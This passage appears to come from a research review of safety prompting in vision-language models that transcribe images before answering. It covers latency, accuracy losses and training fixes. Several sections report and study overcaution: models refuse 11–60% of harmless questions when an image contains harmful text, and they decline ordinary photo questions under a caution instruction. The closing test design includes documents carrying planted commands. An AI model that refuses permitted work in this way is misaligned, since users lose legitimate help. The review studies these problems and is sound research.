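A language model processes its whole prompt more or less at once but writes its output one token at a time, so writing a transcript first delays the answer roughly in proportion to the transcript's length. When Song and colleagues prompted models to transcribe an image, check the text for harm and then respond, average output length rose by 102%. They warn that this may be too slow for real-time services.

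### How long people would wait

The extra wait depends on the length of the transcript (*T* tokens), the length of the safety check (*C* tokens) and the number of tokens the model writes per second (*s*):

$$\text{extra wait} = \frac{T + C}{s}$$

Suppose someone photographs a one-page letter of 650 tokens and asks when their appointment is. At an assumed speed of 60 tokens a second, the model would take about 11 seconds to transcribe the letter before starting a 50-token answer, which would take less than a second. The transcript and answer together would be 14 times as long as the answer alone, not counting the safety check. A one-sentence request in an image might be 20 tokens long and take a third of a second to transcribe.

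The wait is therefore longer for everyday documents than for brief requests like those in FigStep. Transcribing a ten-page contract would take nearly two minutes. A developer could cut the wait to about 11 seconds by transcribing the pages in parallel, in separate calls, but this would not reduce the number of tokens. The judge would still need all the pages together, because someone could split a request across them.

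The 102% average may also understate the increase in output length for harmless documents. When the prompt makes a model refuse a harmful request, a short refusal replaces a long harmful answer, which offsets part of the transcript's length. Song and colleagues give a single average, so it isn't clear how much longer the outputs became when the model had no reason to refuse.

The available figure for trained captioning is smaller but harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that SafeCap training lengthened the average response of Qwen3.5-4B-Base by only about 100 tokens, which takes under two seconds at the same speed. But if the untrained model also wrote captions in that comparison, the figure leaves out most of the captioning time.

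### Writing shorter traces or fewer transcripts

A model could write less before it answers. SafeCoT, also by Ma and colleagues, trained models to give brief reasons for refusing. A 30-token reason would take half a second, though the paper did not measure response times. A brief reason can't replace a transcript, however, if the model needs the exact words to recognise the harm.

A developer could instead have the model transcribe only some images. Skipping images that contain no text would save time on photographs but not on documents. The model could also judge each image quickly and transcribe only if something looked suspicious. If it transcribed one letter in ten, the average extra wait would fall from 11 seconds to about one second, though one user in ten would still wait the full 11.

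The quick judgement relies on the model noticing harm directly from the image, and transcription is meant to make up for the model's weakness at this. ECSO has a similar problem because it captions an image only after the model flags its own draft answer. None of these studies measured how much time selective transcription would save or how many harmful requests it would miss.

With a separate judge, the developer could shorten the wait by generating the answer while another call transcribes and checks the image, and holding the answer back until the check finishes. For a 650-token page and a 650-token answer, the wait would be about 11 seconds instead of 22. This would save almost no time on the appointment question, because the answer takes less than a second to generate.

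### A favourable result on document questions

Song and colleagues tested their prompt on 300 harmless questions that required reading text in images. The prompt caused no refusals and raised the answer scores of all three models.

| Model | Score with the direct prompt | Score with transcription and a safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.387 | 0.550 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.348 | 0.478 |
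| GPT-4.1 | 0.208 | 0.363 |

The score is the average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), a common measure for document questions. The Levenshtein distance *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's answer into the correct one. In its usual form, ANLS divides *d* by the length *L* of the longer of the two answers and gives no credit if they differ too much:

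$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 - d/L & \text{if } d/L < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the correct answer is "12 March 2019", a model that answers "12 March 2018" scores 0.92 despite giving the wrong year. A model that answers "The letter is dated 12 March 2019." scores 0, because the extra words make up more than half of its answer. The measure penalises answering in a full sentence much more heavily than a small reading mistake.

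This makes the low scores with the direct prompt hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 scored 0.208, although it read 99% of the characters in sharp images of other text in the same study. Poor reading probably doesn't fully explain this score, unless the documents were much harder to read.

The comparison prompt may have contributed to the gain. The only direct prompt that Song and colleagues publish is "Answer the questions in the picture and do nothing else." The last clause could discourage a model from looking for the relevant passage or working through the question in writing. But it should also encourage short answers, which ANLS favours, so it could raise or lower the score overall. A third prompt that allowed written reasoning but did not ask for a transcript would show how much of the gain came from transcribing.

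The absence of refusals is also weaker evidence than it seems. With none in 300, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1%. More importantly, the researchers screened the questions to exclude harmful instructions, so the test doesn't show what happens when a harmless document contains alarming words.

### Large losses on rendered test questions

Sun and colleagues found much larger losses in accuracy when they prompted models to transcribe ordinary test questions. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions covering 57 subjects. The researchers rendered the questions as images for the last three columns.

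| Model | Typed | Image, no transcript | One-pass transcription | Two-pass transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.3% | 73.8% | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 62.3% | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4% | 71.0% | 34.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 67.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 37.9% | 42.8% | 0.7% | 44.3% |
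| InternVL3-8B | 59.8% | 33.9% | 0.4% | 71.9% |

One-pass transcription cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by more than half and reduced accuracy to nearly zero for Pixtral-12B and InternVL3-8B. GPT-5.2 lost about 4 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-8B improved. Two-pass transcription avoided these large drops. It also recovered most of the accuracy that some models had lost on arithmetic questions in images, raising Qwen3-VL-8B from 31% to 95%.

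Sun and colleagues conclude that transcribing and then reasoning in one pass is not a natural way for current models to work. But guessing would give about 25% on four-option questions, so a model that scores 0.4% must usually be failing to give an answer that the scoring program accepts. The scores near zero therefore probably don't mean that the models had lost the ability to answer the questions.

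The paper's appendix suggests some possible reasons. The scoring program looked for a final answer between a pair of tags, so a model that transcribed the question and stopped, or answered without the tags, could get no credit. The one-pass prompt also reused the instructions from the two-pass transcription step, which tell the model that it is an OCR system and must not interpret the text. Those instructions apply only to the first call in two-pass transcription, but in one pass they conflict with the request to solve the problem.

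Reaching the output limit is a less likely explanation. One-pass outputs could be up to 4,096 tokens, four times the study's usual limit, and most test questions are short. A model could still reach the limit by repeating itself, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

The setup may also have caused failures unrelated to transcribing. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95% when the image contained both the question and the instruction on how to answer. It scored 4% when the researchers moved the instruction into the typed prompt, without asking for a transcript. One-pass transcription used the same kind of image with a typed instruction, so the model's score of zero there may have had a similar cause.

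InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B also did about as well with one-pass transcription as without it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with the same four-option format. They scored around 30%, so they could at least produce answers the program accepted. InternVL3.5-8B scored 17 points higher on MMLU from its own transcripts than from the original typed questions. A transcript can't contain more of the question than the original, so differences in prompting or scoring must have had a large effect.

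Sun and colleagues classified more than 4,000 errors but left out both kinds of transcription, so the cause of the one-pass failures remains unknown. If the main problem was conflicting instructions or missing tags, training could probably fix it, because every training example would show the model finishing the transcript and then answering in the right format.

### When the layout carries meaning

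With two-pass transcription, InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B solved none of the 164 Python programming problems in HumanEval. Without transcribing, they had solved between 45% and 83% of the problems from images. The other four models lost little or nothing.

Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the transcripts lost the indentation. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block it belongs to, so a transcript can have every visible character correct and still be a broken program. But the models had to write a complete function in their answers and could have restored the indentation there, so something else may also have contributed to the score of exactly zero.

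A count of copying errors would be a poor guide to such failures. In the two-pass tests, the share of words copied wrongly correlated only weakly with answer accuracy (−0.24). Sun and colleagues suggest that mistakes in a few important places, such as a mathematical operator or a variable name, matter more than the overall error rate. The same is probably true of tables, where a transcript can include every number but put some under the wrong heading.

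### Smaller losses on real documents

Many of the rendered questions look unlike anything people would normally upload. Sun and colleagues also used real documents, where the losses were much smaller. In one test, they gave models the pages of a research paper and asked a question about it. The table shows how often another model judged the answer correct, with half credit for partly correct answers.

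| Model | Paper as text | Page images, no transcript | Page images, one-pass transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3% | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0% | 69.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 66.3% | 57.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.4% | 57.7% | 55.7% |

No model's score collapsed, and GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B lost at most 2 points, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost 19, which would matter to anyone using it to read papers. On a smaller test of 100 questions about Wikipedia screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85.5% without transcribing and at least 84% with either kind of transcription.

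The long papers are a limited test of transcription, however, because the output limit of 4,096 tokens was too short for a model to copy many of them in full and still answer. Some models may have transcribed only part of the paper or skipped the transcript. The researchers left two-pass transcription out of this test because it would have taken too much computation.

All five models did better with page images than with the text of the same papers. Sun and colleagues think this is because developers train models on many real PDF pages. The result weakens the case for replacing a document with its transcript. The researchers estimate that processing a paper as images takes Qwen3-VL-8B 6.5 times as much computation as processing it as text. A service could save money by keeping only the transcript for follow-up questions, but these results suggest that the answers might get worse.

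### What SafeCap recovered through training

SafeCap provides some evidence that training can recover the losses prompting causes, although it trained models to write captions, not verbatim transcripts. Ma and colleagues tested the models on six benchmarks of ordinary image tasks, such as judging where objects are and answering general questions about pictures. The table gives the average scores.

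| Model | Answers directly, before training | Captions first, before training | Captions first, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48.5 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 46.2 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.4 | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 53.3 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Prompting for a caption lowered the average by 3 to 7 points in three of the four models and hardly lowered it in the fourth. Training recovered all or nearly all of the loss in those three, and Qwen3.5-2B ended up scoring higher than when it had answered directly.

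Scores on some individual tests changed more than the averages. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, Qwen3.5-2B-Base fell from 43% to 20% when it had to write a caption first, and training brought it back to 40%. Some of the other changes may be noise. VPCT, a test of physical reasoning, accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement in Qwen3.5-2B's average after training, but VPCT scores had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs of Qwen3.5-4B-Base with different random seeds.

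Training can lower this performance. After supervised fine-tuning on the same data, Qwen3.5-4B-Base averaged 46.9 when it captioned first, about 6 points below the untrained model. Ma and colleagues report that this version often produced malformed caption blocks. SafeCap's reward required the right format and gave credit for useful answers, and either could explain why SafeCap did better.

None of the six benchmarks is dedicated to documents such as invoices, where a transcript has to put the right figure in the right row. The SafeCap results suggest that a model can learn to write something before answering without losing general ability, but they don't show that it would stay accurate after transcribing a long page.

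### Harmless tasks with alarming words

Some requests are harmless even though they include harmful text. A tenant might ask for a translation of a threatening letter, or a moderator might upload a post and ask which rule it breaks.

Under Song and colleagues' prompt, harmful text in the image is reason enough to refuse, so a model might refuse to translate a letter that threatens to burn down a house. A better instruction would have the model judge whether fulfilling the request would help someone cause harm.

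Even without a transcript or a safety prompt, models often refuse harmless questions that come with harmful text. In the neuron study by Li and colleagues, models refused 1% to 6% of harmless questions with no image and 11% to 60% with an unrelated image of a harmful request. The table shows these rates for five of the models, and how often they refused when a typed prompt asked for steps to carry out the activity in the same images.

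| Model | Harmless question, no image | Harmless question, harmful text in the image | Request for steps, harmful text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 55% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 32% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 1% | 12% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2% | 11% | 100% |

Qwen3.5-9B refused every request for harmful steps but only 11% of the harmless questions. A model can therefore be strict about harmful requests and still take into account what the user wants. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B refused more than half of the harmless questions, so greater size did not ensure this.

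Transcribing could make the problem worse by turning the alarming words into text, the form that most strongly triggers refusals in these models. It could also help if the model learned to separate the words in the image from the user's request. The study doesn't show which would happen, because its models did not transcribe. Its questions were also unrelated to the images, whereas a translator or moderator needs the model to work with the harmful words.

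A general instruction to be careful can also make models withhold answers they could give. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models questions about ordinary photographs, with and without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered essentially every question without the instruction, but declined 28% to 56% of them with it, depending on the benchmark. LLaVA-1.6-7B declined 3% to 13% with the instruction.

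The models were still using the images when they declined to answer. Corrupting an image changed how strongly the model favoured the first word of its reply, even when it declined. Gupta and Chakraborty then identified the direction in the model's internal representations that separated declining from answering, and subtracted it. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, this reduced the share of questions Qwen3-VL-8B declined from 32% to 9% and raised the share it answered correctly from 63% to 81%.

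But some of the caution was justified. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there, the same change raised correct answers from 41% to 68% and wrong answers from 3% to 33%, so slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong.

That instruction was about uncertainty rather than harm, and the images were photographs, so the study is only indirect evidence about documents. Still, if a transcript of a blurred receipt has several words marked as illegible, a model trained to check its transcript carefully might decline to give the total even when the total is clear.

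The amount of safety training also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. When Ma and colleagues cut the number of unsafe training examples from 2,030 to 100 in the SafeCoT experiments, the Llama model trained with stock explanations answered 91% of safe questions, up from 67%, and refused 46% of unsafe ones, down from 52%. A developer who sees many false refusals may therefore get a better balance by using fewer unsafe examples, although direct fine-tuning on bare refusals can produce blanket refusal. This experiment used photographs and stock explanations, so the best number for transcription could be very different.

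### What a fair test set would contain

A fair test would use documents that people upload, including phone photographs of letters, receipts, scanned forms, tables, screenshots of code and long reports. Some should be in languages other than English, and some hard to read. The results should be broken down by document type, because the average could be good even if the model failed completely on code.

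Each document would need ordinary questions with known answers. The researchers would compare models that answer directly, reason in writing without a transcript, or transcribe in one or two passes. They would also test a model trained to transcribe first and one trained by self-distillation, which can improve answers to rendered questions without a transcript. Every model should get the same answer-format instructions and a long enough output limit to finish. Scorers should count missing or badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones, and should run any code rather than compare its text with a reference.

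To measure over-refusal, the test would vary the document and the task separately:

| | Harmless task | Harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming document | Translate a threatening letter for the person who received it | Rewrite the letter so that it frightens the recipient more |
| Ordinary document | Find the date of an appointment | Use a neighbour's calendar to work out when to break in |

A model that judged only the transcript would treat both tasks in each row alike, so it could fail to recognize the burglary request as harmful or refuse the harmless translation. The set should also include documents that would be dangerous even to translate, such as instructions for making a weapon, so that a model couldn't score well by allowing every translation. A few ordinary documents should contain planted commands, since transcribing them can make a model more likely to follow them.

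Measuring a low refusal rate would require many alarming documents. If a model refused none of 1,000 harmless tasks, the true refusal rate would probably be below 0.3%. Researchers should also record the time until the answer begins, grouped by document length, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.
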